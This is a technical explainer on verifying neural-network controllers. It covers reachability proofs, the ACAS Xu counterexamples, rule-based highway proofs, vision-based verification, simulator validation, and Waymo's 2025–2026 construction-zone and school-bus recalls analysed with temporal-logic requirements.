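A neural network can turn a simple set of states into a very complicated one. Most tools therefore over-approximate the true set by enclosing it in a simpler shape, such as a box, that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one, so the proof is valid. If it does contain one, a real trajectory may or may not reach that state.

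The table compares the true ranges in the example with a box calculation that tracks the range of each quantity separately:

| Second | True gap (m) | Gap in the box (m) | True closing speed (m/s) | Closing speed in the box (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 16 to 20 | 16 to 20 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 8 |
| 3 | 12 to 20 | 8 to 24 | 0 | −8 to 8 |

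At second 1, the box contains closing speeds from 0 to 4 m/s and braking from 0 to 4 m/s², but it does not record that the follower brakes whenever it is closing. It therefore allows for a follower that closes at 4 m/s without braking while the lead car brakes again, which leads to a gap of 8 m and a false alarm. If the evaluator treats closing speeds of 0 and 4 m/s at second 1 as separate cases, the follower's braking has a single value in each. The lowest gap at second 3 is then 12 m, and the proof succeeds for these three seconds.

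Tools automate this splitting. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the starting states into cells and calculates lower and upper bounds on the robustness of all trajectories from each cell. A cell satisfies the requirement if the lower bound is at least zero, violates it if the upper bound is negative, and is otherwise unknown. Some unknown cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states, and only splitting along the boundary between them can resolve these cells. In others, every starting state has the same outcome, but the enclosing sets are too loose to prove it.

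The excess also grows with every step, because each enclosing set starts from the previous one. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) shows this for a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. With one control decision per second, the researchers could verify that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90% of the cells. With ten decisions per second the share fell to 76%, and with 100 it fell to zero. More frequent control normally improves steering, so the drop comes from the verification method rather than from the aircraft's behavior.

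To fix this, they replace the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, and analyse continuous control directly. This raised the share to 84%. However, their tools could neither confirm nor refute the error margins for about 80% of the cells, so this figure is not yet fully proven.

### One output and the whole loop

Many proofs about neural networks concern a single output. Well-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. One property they wanted to prove is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

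A network can have this property and still cause a collision. It might command the turn too late or in the wrong direction, or reverse it a second later. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore set out to verify the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their results concern an early set of networks and do not show that the original table is unsafe.

### Working backwards from a near-collision

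Once a second, the networks receive the other aircraft's (the intruder's) distance, direction and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The networks then advise either no turn or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second). Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, beyond the networks' operating range.

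Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the unsafe states into cells. The coarsest grid has steps of 500 ft in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5° in heading. Together with the previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is shrinking, this gives 1,267,200 cells.
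2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is exact.
3. Round these earlier states to the grid and run the network on each rounded state. Keep only the states in which it gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which shows that the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which gives a complete path from a legitimate start to a near-collision.
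5. Replay that start with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still come within 500 ft, the counterexample is real. If they don't, use a finer grid and try again.

Rounding the inputs to a grid gives the controller the same output throughout each cell, so a finite number of queries covers all states. The evaluator needs only query access and a model of how the aircraft move. The method works for networks of any size or type, but not for those with many inputs, such as the pixels of a camera image, because the grid would have far too many cells.

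### The collisions it found

Bak and Tran usually had a real counterexample within a minute. They describe four in detail:

| Own aircraft (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft keeps turning right as the vertical separation runs out |
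| 111 | 390 | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision |

Extending the networks' range might fix the first case. In the last case, the flip coincides with a jump in one of the inputs, the angle to the intruder. When the direction to the intruder passes straight behind the aircraft, this angle changes from −180° to 180° although the aircraft have hardly moved.

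The second case is the most worrying. The intruder approaches from behind, and the slower aircraft is already moving clear of its path. Given their starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if both had flown straight. Instead, when they are about 54,500 ft apart, the network commands the slower aircraft to turn right and keeps it turning for the next 54 seconds, until they are 254 ft apart.

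### What random simulation would have found

Earlier researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 200 batches of the same size, 100 with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the vertical separation shrinking. They drew speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range and included no sensor noise.

| | Same altitude | Shrinking vertical separation |
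|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate failure rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated failure | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a failure found backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With an average of 0.07 failures per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none. An evaluator with one failure-free batch could correctly report, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below two in a million. But the evaluator would not learn from that batch that the networks can cause a near-collision even with perfect sensors.

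Almost all the simulated failures at equal altitude involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s. In 150 million runs, no failure involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, whereas the backward method found a failure with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s. Bak and Tran compared their method only with uniform random sampling. A guided search like those described in the previous section might have found some of these cases too.

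### Collisions that a risk ratio hides

Aviation researchers usually judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio, which compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives it as a weighted sum over simulated encounters:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P(\text{near-collision} \mid \text{system})_i}{\sum_i w_i\, P(\text{near-collision} \mid \text{no system})_i},$$

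where the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> comes from a model of how often such encounters occur.

In a report on TCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft with pilots on board, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) sorts near-collisions into three groups. Resolved ones occur only without the system, unresolved ones occur both with and without it, and induced ones occur only with it. If *R*, *U* and *I* are the weighted numbers in these groups, the risk ratio is (*U* + *I*)/(*U* + *R*).

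Suppose 1,000 near-collisions would occur without any system. One system prevents 980 of them and causes no new ones. Another prevents all 1,000 but causes 20 in encounters that would have ended safely. Both have a risk ratio of 2%. The turn back into the intruder's path is an induced near-collision, but a rare case like this barely changes the ratio when the system prevents many others.

In a test of a TCAS update with 500,000 simulated encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found that the risk ratio fell from 1.61% to 1.59% when both aircraft followed their advisories. These figures do not show how many of the remaining near-collisions TCAS caused. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) calculates separate ratios for unresolved and induced near-collisions. It notes that some induced near-collisions are expected, but that a large number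 may mean the logic creates a hazard under specific conditions.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the counterexamples involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s for the system's own aircraft, using a finer grid. The proof checked 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It cannot be extended much below 1,000 ft/s, because one of the counterexamples above has the aircraft at 964 ft/s.

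The proof covers only the networks with rounded inputs. The original networks could behave differently between the grid points, so an operator relying on the proof would also have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that this could suit certification, since the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table and usually performs only slightly worse.

The proof also relies on all the favourable assumptions, so it does not cover an intruder that turns, a pilot who reacts late or a sensor that misjudges the distance.

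The method also checks the distance only once a second, so an intruder can enter and leave the danger zone between two checks. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 1,200 ft/s each, they close at 2,400 ft/s, and the intruder crosses the 1,000 ft wide zone in 0.42 s. The proof covers all starting distances, so it probably includes a very similar encounter in which a check falls inside the zone, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets slightly would extend the analysis to continuous time.

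An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, but it covered only one fixed pair of speeds and took 227 processor-hours. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours if all 128 processors were busy.

### Proving a set of rules safe for unlimited time

Another approach starts with the rules that a safe controller must follow and considers the network only afterwards. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated car on a single-lane highway. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

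The rules specify which accelerations the car may choose in each state. Suppose the controller makes a decision at least every *T* seconds. The lead car may brake at up to *b*<sub>L</sub>, and the following car can always brake at *b*<sub>F</sub> or more. The follower may choose an acceleration *a* for the next interval if it could still brake in time afterwards. If it does not stop within the interval, the gap must be larger than the RSS distance introduced earlier, with *T* as the response time and *a* as the acceleration under consideration instead of a fixed worst case. For two cars at 30 m/s, with *T* = 1 s, *b*<sub>F</sub> = 6 m/s² and *b*<sub>L</sub> = 8 m/s², the rules are:

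| Choice for the next second | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | More than 66 m |
| Hold speed | More than 48.75 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | More than 18.75 m |

Like the RSS proof, this one works by induction. Every permitted choice leaves a large enough gap that braking at the next decision can still prevent a crash, so the guarantee covers trips of any length. It holds even if the available braking and the time between decisions vary within their bounds.

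The evaluator then searches for a state in which braking could still prevent a crash but the network chooses an action that the rules forbid. Proving that no such state exists only requires reasoning about a single network output at a time, yet it is enough to prove the closed loop safe because the induction already covers the motion of the cars. The check requires the network's weights. If the network is a black box, the evaluator can instead put a shield around the controller that blocks forbidden actions while it drives.

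### Two networks that failed the check

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks in highway-env, a widely available driving simulator, and looked for every region of states in which each network breaks the rules. They then started simulated runs from these regions.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with forbidden choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Computing time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
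| Crashes found, ordinary lead car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, lead car makes an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the check of the second network also included scenes with up to five cars.

The first network's training had rarely included a lead car that braked hard. The researchers tested the network behind such a car, from starting conditions where braking could have prevented a crash. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a shield and in none with one.

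The second network's training added emergency stops and used mostly recoverable starts. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking lead car, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate under those test conditions. The check still found thousands of starts from which it crashed. The test runs drew their starts from the simulator's usual distribution with fewer cars on the road, and evidently missed the regions containing these failures.

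### When the model and the simulator disagree

The proof and the simulator were supposed to describe the same highway, but Prebet and colleagues found several differences:

- In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when it "brakes". The researchers had to train new networks that control acceleration directly.
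- The simulated car always brakes with full force, while the written specification allows for weaker brakes. The first network learned to rely on full force.
- The simulator occasionally produces speeds outside the permitted range. The shield treats such states as outside its model and would have switched itself off, so the researchers loosened its speed limits.

In the strangest disagreement, the second network's car crashed even though it braked fully from a state in which the proof guarantees that braking prevents a crash. This happened in 181 cases with an ordinary lead car and in 40 with a braking one. The crashes occurred because the simulator moves the cars in short steps and treats their speed as constant during each one, and they disappeared with finer steps. The car-following table in the first section uses the same approximation with one-second steps. It gives a gap of 12 m at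 second 3, whereas continuous braking would give 10 m.

Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, because the model follows the written specification, but they acknowledge that the error is sometimes in the model. Their model leaves out lane changes and assumes that the controller knows all positions and speeds exactly. For scenes with more than two cars, they also assume that each extra car is faster than the one behind it. That assumption often fails on real motorways, for example at the end of a traffic jam.

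### Controllers that use a camera

Proving the safety of a controller that acts on camera images requires an additional model, because no known equation gives the image a camera will record in each state. Evaluators replace the camera with a trained image generator and prove safety for the system that contains the generator.

Researchers disagree about how much the generated images should vary. Many generators take random numbers as an extra input, so one state can produce many images. Geng and colleagues argue that these numbers have no physical meaning and that allowing for all their values makes the reachable sets far too large. Their generator produces one image for each state. They also split cells along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. Together, these changes reduced the share of starting states whose safety was unknown from 21.88% to 8.18% for a simulated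 pole-balancing cart. But a proof with one image per state doesn't cover changes in light or weather.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie it to physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Their main test is a car that must stop before an obstacle, using 32 × 32 pixel images. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and run simulations in each to look for failures. Where they find none, they try to prove the cell safe with forward and backward calculations.

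| Images | Image generator | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Older, random inputs | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New, physical inputs | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The greyscale result clearly improves on the best previous method, which had left 38% of the cells unresolved. Backward calculations settled more than half of the cells that were proved safe. In the colour version, nearly all of the unresolved cells were ones the researchers had not yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

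But the complete result relies on the older greyscale generator, which is less realistic than the new colour one. On a scale where 1 means two images have the same structure, the greyscale generator scores 0.449 against simulated camera images that were not in its training data, while the colour generator scores 0.823. No theorem relates either generator's images to those from a real camera.

The type of network also affects how much can be proved safe. In 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe when a small convolutional network estimated distance, but only 10 with the benchmark's original distance estimator, which is larger and uses attention. The original estimator is more than twice as accurate but much harder to verify.

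### Proof combined with sampling

The number of state variables limits what can be proved, even for a system without a camera. The standard method for calculating backward sets for general motion uses a grid over all the variables. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, call this method practically intractable beyond about five variables. Three cars that must avoid each other have nine, and a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10¹⁸ states.

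Lin and Bansal instead train a network to approximate the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. They then simulate trajectories from random starts outside this set and count the failures. The binomial formula used earlier for failure rates bounds the share of supposedly safe starts that are unsafe. Lowering the guaranteed share of safe starts from 99.999% to 99.974% let them enlarge the certified region by about 45%. The guarantee is statistical, so the region may still contain unsafe states.

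Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, sample only the starting states. For each one, they try to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for a fixed number of steps, whatever images the generator produces. If they succeed for *V* of *N* starts, then with confidence 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

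With their 2,000 starts, this formula would guarantee only 97.0% at 95% confidence even if every proof succeeded. The exact binomial bound would give 99.85%.

Their images are greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels. The guarantee also assumes that every image the real camera could record lies within a known distance of one the generator can produce. They adapted the generator for a small physical car in a model city using 400 labelled photographs, but these cannot establish that the assumption holds for every image the car might see.

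## Comparing what each check misses and combining them

A proof about two cars in one lane doesn't cover a third car cutting in, and a crash count misses a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anything. The table lists six kinds of violation a learned driving controller could commit and shows which checks would catch each one.

| Violation | Time-to-collision (TTC) on recorded runs | Temporal rule on recorded runs | Failure-rate bound | Guided search in a simulator | Proof within a model |
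|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close following at equal speed | No. TTC is infinite, though gap time and RSS reveal the danger | Yes, if a rule sets a minimum headway | Only if the evaluator counts short headways as violations | Yes, if the score includes headway | Yes. Holding speed at a short gap breaks the braking rules |
| Poor response to a sudden cut-in | Usually too late, because the other car has no TTC until it is in the lane | Yes, if the rule covers the gap after the cut-in | Yes, if cut-ins are as common in the runs as on the road | Yes, if the search controls the neighbouring cars | Only if the model allows lane changes |
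| Slow drift or oscillation | No. Each moment looks safe | Yes, with a rule that covers a stretch of time | Only if such a rule defines the violation | Yes, if the score is the robustness of such a rule | Sometimes. The enclosing sets grow with every step, so long runs may stay unresolved |
| Failure at a rare combination of speeds | Only if the log contains it | Only if the log contains it | Rarely. The bound limits how often it happens without revealing it | Often, but the search may settle on a commoner failure | Yes. The proof covers every combination in the model, as with ACAS Xu |
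| Broken traffic rule without a crash | No, unless another road user is close | Yes, if somebody wrote the rule and the log records the sign or signal | Not if the evaluator counts only crashes | Only if the simulator contains the sign and the score includes the rule | Only if the model contains the sign |
| Sensor error outside the model | No, if TTC comes from the same sensor | No, if the log comes from the same sensor | Yes on the road, but not in a simulator that lacks the error | No. The search varies only what the simulator can vary | No. The proof assumes the error cannot happen |

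Many of the "yes" entries depend on the formula being right. The temporal check, the failure-rate bound and the search can all use the same formula, and if that formula leaves out a violation, all three miss it.

The checks can also rely on the same faulty data. If a car's sensors record another vehicle in the wrong place, an evaluator who uses that car's log to compute TTC and check a temporal rule will get both wrong. Independent measurements, for example from roadside cameras, avoid this.

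An evaluator with good rules, a simulator and a small enough model can cover close following, cut-ins, drift and rare speed combinations fairly well. Traffic violations and unmodelled sensor errors are harder to cover, and Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 involve traffic rules and perception.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction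 zones better and to slow down when it detected that the car might be in one.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

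Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones three days later. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. As of 30 November it had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

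Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they leave its crash rates unchanged. A simple requirement would have caught them:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{lane closed} \wedge \text{car in lane}).$$

Anyone could have written the rule against driving in closed lanes beforehand, since human drivers already have to obey it. It's harder to determine from a log when a lane is closed. For planned closures like those in Phoenix, an evaluator could compare the car's recorded positions with the road authority's schedule, without camera images or access to the controller. For unplanned closures, someone would have to review the camera images.

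The attempt to pass the police is different. Only someone who knew that police vehicles sometimes hold back traffic could have written a rule about it. But a general rule against overtaking on the shoulder would also have flagged the run, so broad rules about the car's own behaviour are useful because they can catch situations nobody had thought of.

The rate of these incidents also determines how long it takes to confirm a fix. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. If incidents are independent, Waymo would need about two weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that an update had lowered this rate. It would need longer if several cars tend to enter the same closure, as they did on Route 101.

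### Waymo cars passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and prompt it to move.

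Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions resulting from this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, which gives roughly 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's rate of injury crashes. There were probably more violations than citations, because not every violation leads to a citation.

The wording of the requirement matters here. Consider three versions:

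| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop within 5 s of reaching a bus with active signals | Passes a car that stops and then drives on too early |
| Once stopped, remain stopped until the signals are off | Passes a car that never fully stops |
| Never pass the bus while its signals are active | Catches both cars |

The second row matches the first incident that Waymo later identified, in which the car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on. The run would have satisfied the "remain stopped" rule vacuously, because the car never stopped.

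This requirement was known in advance, because it was already law and Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses. A change to another part of the software caused the failure. To catch it, a tester would have had to rerun the school-bus scenarios on the new release, with buses that kept their signals on long enough for the waiting car to start moving.

Waymo installed a fix by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

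A check of the car's own log might have passed this run. If the log recorded the remote assistant's answer as fact, the bus's signals would count as off and no rule would apply. The bus's own cameras gave an independent record. The closed loop also includes the assistant, so a simulation in which the assistant is always right can't produce this failure.

Comparison with human drivers would not have revealed the illegal pass either, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Such a comparison helps estimate the added risk, but the behaviour is illegal however often human drivers do it.

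In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (Campus Safety, 2026) had already reported 20 in Austin by early January. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

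### Errors in the simulator

All simulated checks share the simulator's errors. If the simulator has no school buses, neither a guided search nor a million random runs will reveal how the car responds to them. Five practitioners at the car company that Song and colleagues studied rated 12 open questions about testing. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality scored 4.20 out of 5, behind only two questions about testing end-to-end driving systems (4.40 each).

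Evaluators can test individual parts of a simulator, for example by comparing simulated and real stopping distances, and can also compare its traffic with real traffic. In the Leeds study by Liu and colleagues, the crash rate at one simulated junction was more than 10,000 times the rate in police records, so almost all of the simulated crashes were artifacts of the simulation.

A stricter test replays recorded runs in the simulator. The evaluator starts the simulator in the recorded state, gives the lead car its recorded motion, and compares the simulated gap with the real one. If the largest error in 300 independent replays is 1.5 m, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error will stay within 1.5 m in at least 99% of runs from the same source. If the gap in a simulated run from that source never falls below 11.5 m, the real run would very probably satisfy the 10 m rule too. But a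 guided search looks for unusual conditions, and the replays may not include any similar ones.

The most direct test repeats simulated runs on a track. Some failures will occur only in the simulator, like the crashes that Prebet and colleagues traced to its time steps. These waste engineers' time. Failures that occur only in reality are more dangerous, and to find them the evaluator has to repeat runs that passed in simulation. The two kinds of evidence combine as follows:

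$$p_{\text{real}} \le P(\text{fails in simulator}) + P(\text{fails in reality} \mid \text{passes in simulator}).$$

Suppose a million simulated runs contain no failure, and the evaluator repeats 300 of them, chosen at random, on a track, also without a failure. The simulated failure rate is below three in a million, but the probability that a run that passes in simulation would fail on the track could still be 1%. The real failure rate is therefore bounded only at about 1%, which 300 random track runs would have shown without any simulation. Simulation is very useful for finding failures, but it can't show that the real failure rate is low unless there are other grounds for trusting it.

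### Choosing the checks

The choice depends on the evaluator's access and on the question. Each level of access in the table adds to the ones above it.

| Access | Did this run break a rule? | How often do violations occur? | Can a violation occur at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | Check temporal rules, and use surrogate measures to rank the runs that pass | Use the binomial bound, if the runs are a fair sample | Only a recorded violation can settle it |
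| Simulator | Check the same rules on simulated runs | Bound the simulated rate, with importance sampling if failures are rare | Use a guided search |
| Query access | No change | No change | With few inputs, round them to a grid and check every cell |
| Weights | No change | No change | Prove properties of whole regions of inputs, if the network is small enough |

The search for failures should come before the evaluator starts counting runs, because each failure found will probably lead to a fix, which restarts the count. Once the search stops finding failures, the developer freezes the software and the evaluator draws fresh runs.

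### Working through a car-following controller

Suppose a learned controller receives the gap between two cars and their speeds once a second and outputs an acceleration. It has no memory and always gives the same output for the same input. The evaluator can query the controller and has a simulator and a test track.

*Requirements.* With *d* as the gap, *h* as the headway and *v* as the follower's speed, the evaluator writes three rules for a road with a limit of 30 m/s:

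$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}\; d > 0\\
&\mathbf{G}\big(h < 1 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}\; h \ge 1\big)\\
&\mathbf{G}\big(h > 3 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,(h \le 3 \,\vee\, v \ge 25)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first rule forbids contact, and the second is the stricter form of the earlier headway rule. Under the third, if the headway exceeds 3 s, the follower must catch up or reach 25 m/s within 20 s, so a parked car can't satisfy the rule.

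The search varies the lead car's acceleration, the error in the measured gap, and the time and distance at which another car cuts in. The evaluator searches for violations of each rule separately, because the rules' scores have different units, and compares the results with those of a random search that uses the same number of simulations. The evaluator also runs the search on a copy of the controller that reacts a second late, to check that the search can find a known fault.

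To show that fewer than one simulated run in 1,000 breaks a rule, the evaluator needs 2,995 fresh runs without a violation. Testing the headway rule takes more runs, because only those with a headway below 1 s test the controller's response. If one run in 20 has such a headway, the evaluator needs about 6,000 runs to collect 300 of them. If all 300 pass, the controller fails in less than 1% of such runs. On the track, 300 runs without a violation would show that the real failure rate is below 1% in the conditions the track can reproduce.

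To prove that a controller obeys the rule against contact, the evaluator can combine two methods from the previous section. The first is to round the controller's inputs, with the gap rounded to the nearest 0.5 m and both speeds to the nearest 0.5 m/s. This gives about 2.6 million cells for gaps up to 200 m and speeds up to 40 m/s. The controller makes the same choice everywhere in a cell, so the evaluator needs only one query per cell. The evaluator then checks that choice against the braking rules that Prebet and colleagues proved safe, using the worst state in the cell.

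Suppose the controller chooses to hold its speed in a cell where both speeds round to 30 m/s. In the worst state, the follower is travelling at 30.25 m/s and the lead car at 29.75 m/s. With the braking limits from earlier (6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the lead car), the rule then needs

$$30.25 + \frac{30.25^2}{12} - \frac{29.75^2}{16} \approx 51.2 \text{ m},$$

compared with 48.75 m if both speeds were exactly 30 m/s. Rounding therefore costs about 2.5 m of gap. If every cell passes, the car will never hit the car ahead within the model, on a trip of any length, provided it starts with enough room to brake. This takes no access to the weights, but the manufacturer must install the rounding in the car. A known limit on sensor error can go into the same calculation by widening each cell.

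The proof doesn't cover cut-ins, wet roads, or a sensor that misses the lead car entirely. The headway and progress rules have only statistical support. None of the three rules forbids needless braking that is too sharp for the car behind to stop in time. Only monitoring on the road, preferably with independent sensors, could reveal failures that the evaluator left out of the rules, the simulator and the model.

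### What a validation report must state

Readers can judge a validation report only if it includes:

- the software version, and every change since the last full test
- each requirement as a formula, with its units, thresholds and time limits
- how the evaluator chose the runs, how many there were, and how many triggered each rule
- all violations, including those from versions that the developer later fixed or discarded
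- whose sensors produced the data, and whether a remote assistant took part
- how many simulated runs the evaluator repeated physically, and how many disagreed in each direction
- the search algorithm, its score, the disturbances it could vary, the number of simulations, and its results on a known fault
- the assumptions behind any proof, the states it left unresolved, and any changes the operator must install
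- the conditions that no check covered.

Practitioners also want to know how much evidence they can reuse after an update, a question that scored 3.80 in the ratings Song and colleagues collected. The school-bus case suggests rerunning the tests for every requirement, even those that seem unrelated to the update.

### What the rules let assessors see

China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed the UN regulation on automated driving systems that countries adopted in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

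*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the regulation requires product-safety documentation and prescribes assessment methods, in addition to the safety management, testing and monitoring mentioned in the first section. The Straits Times adds that manufacturers must record data. An assessor could use these documents and records to check much of the list above, but would also need a simulator or query access to run an independent search or proof.

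In the United States, public recall filings give a useful account of what went wrong but much less detail about the testing. Waymo wrote that it released the school-bus fix after "successful validation". Its filing doesn't describe the tests or give the number of school buses the cars encountered, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate before or after the fix.

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving will stay until the company demonstrates effective corrections. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones. Testing this requires a numerical threshold for "reliably". If the cars entered none of 300 test closures, that would show, at 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than 1% of closures. But if the fleet met 100 closures a day during the 37 days in which the eight incidents occurred, the cars entered only about 0.2%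 of them, and the software that led to the ban would have passed the same test more than half the time.
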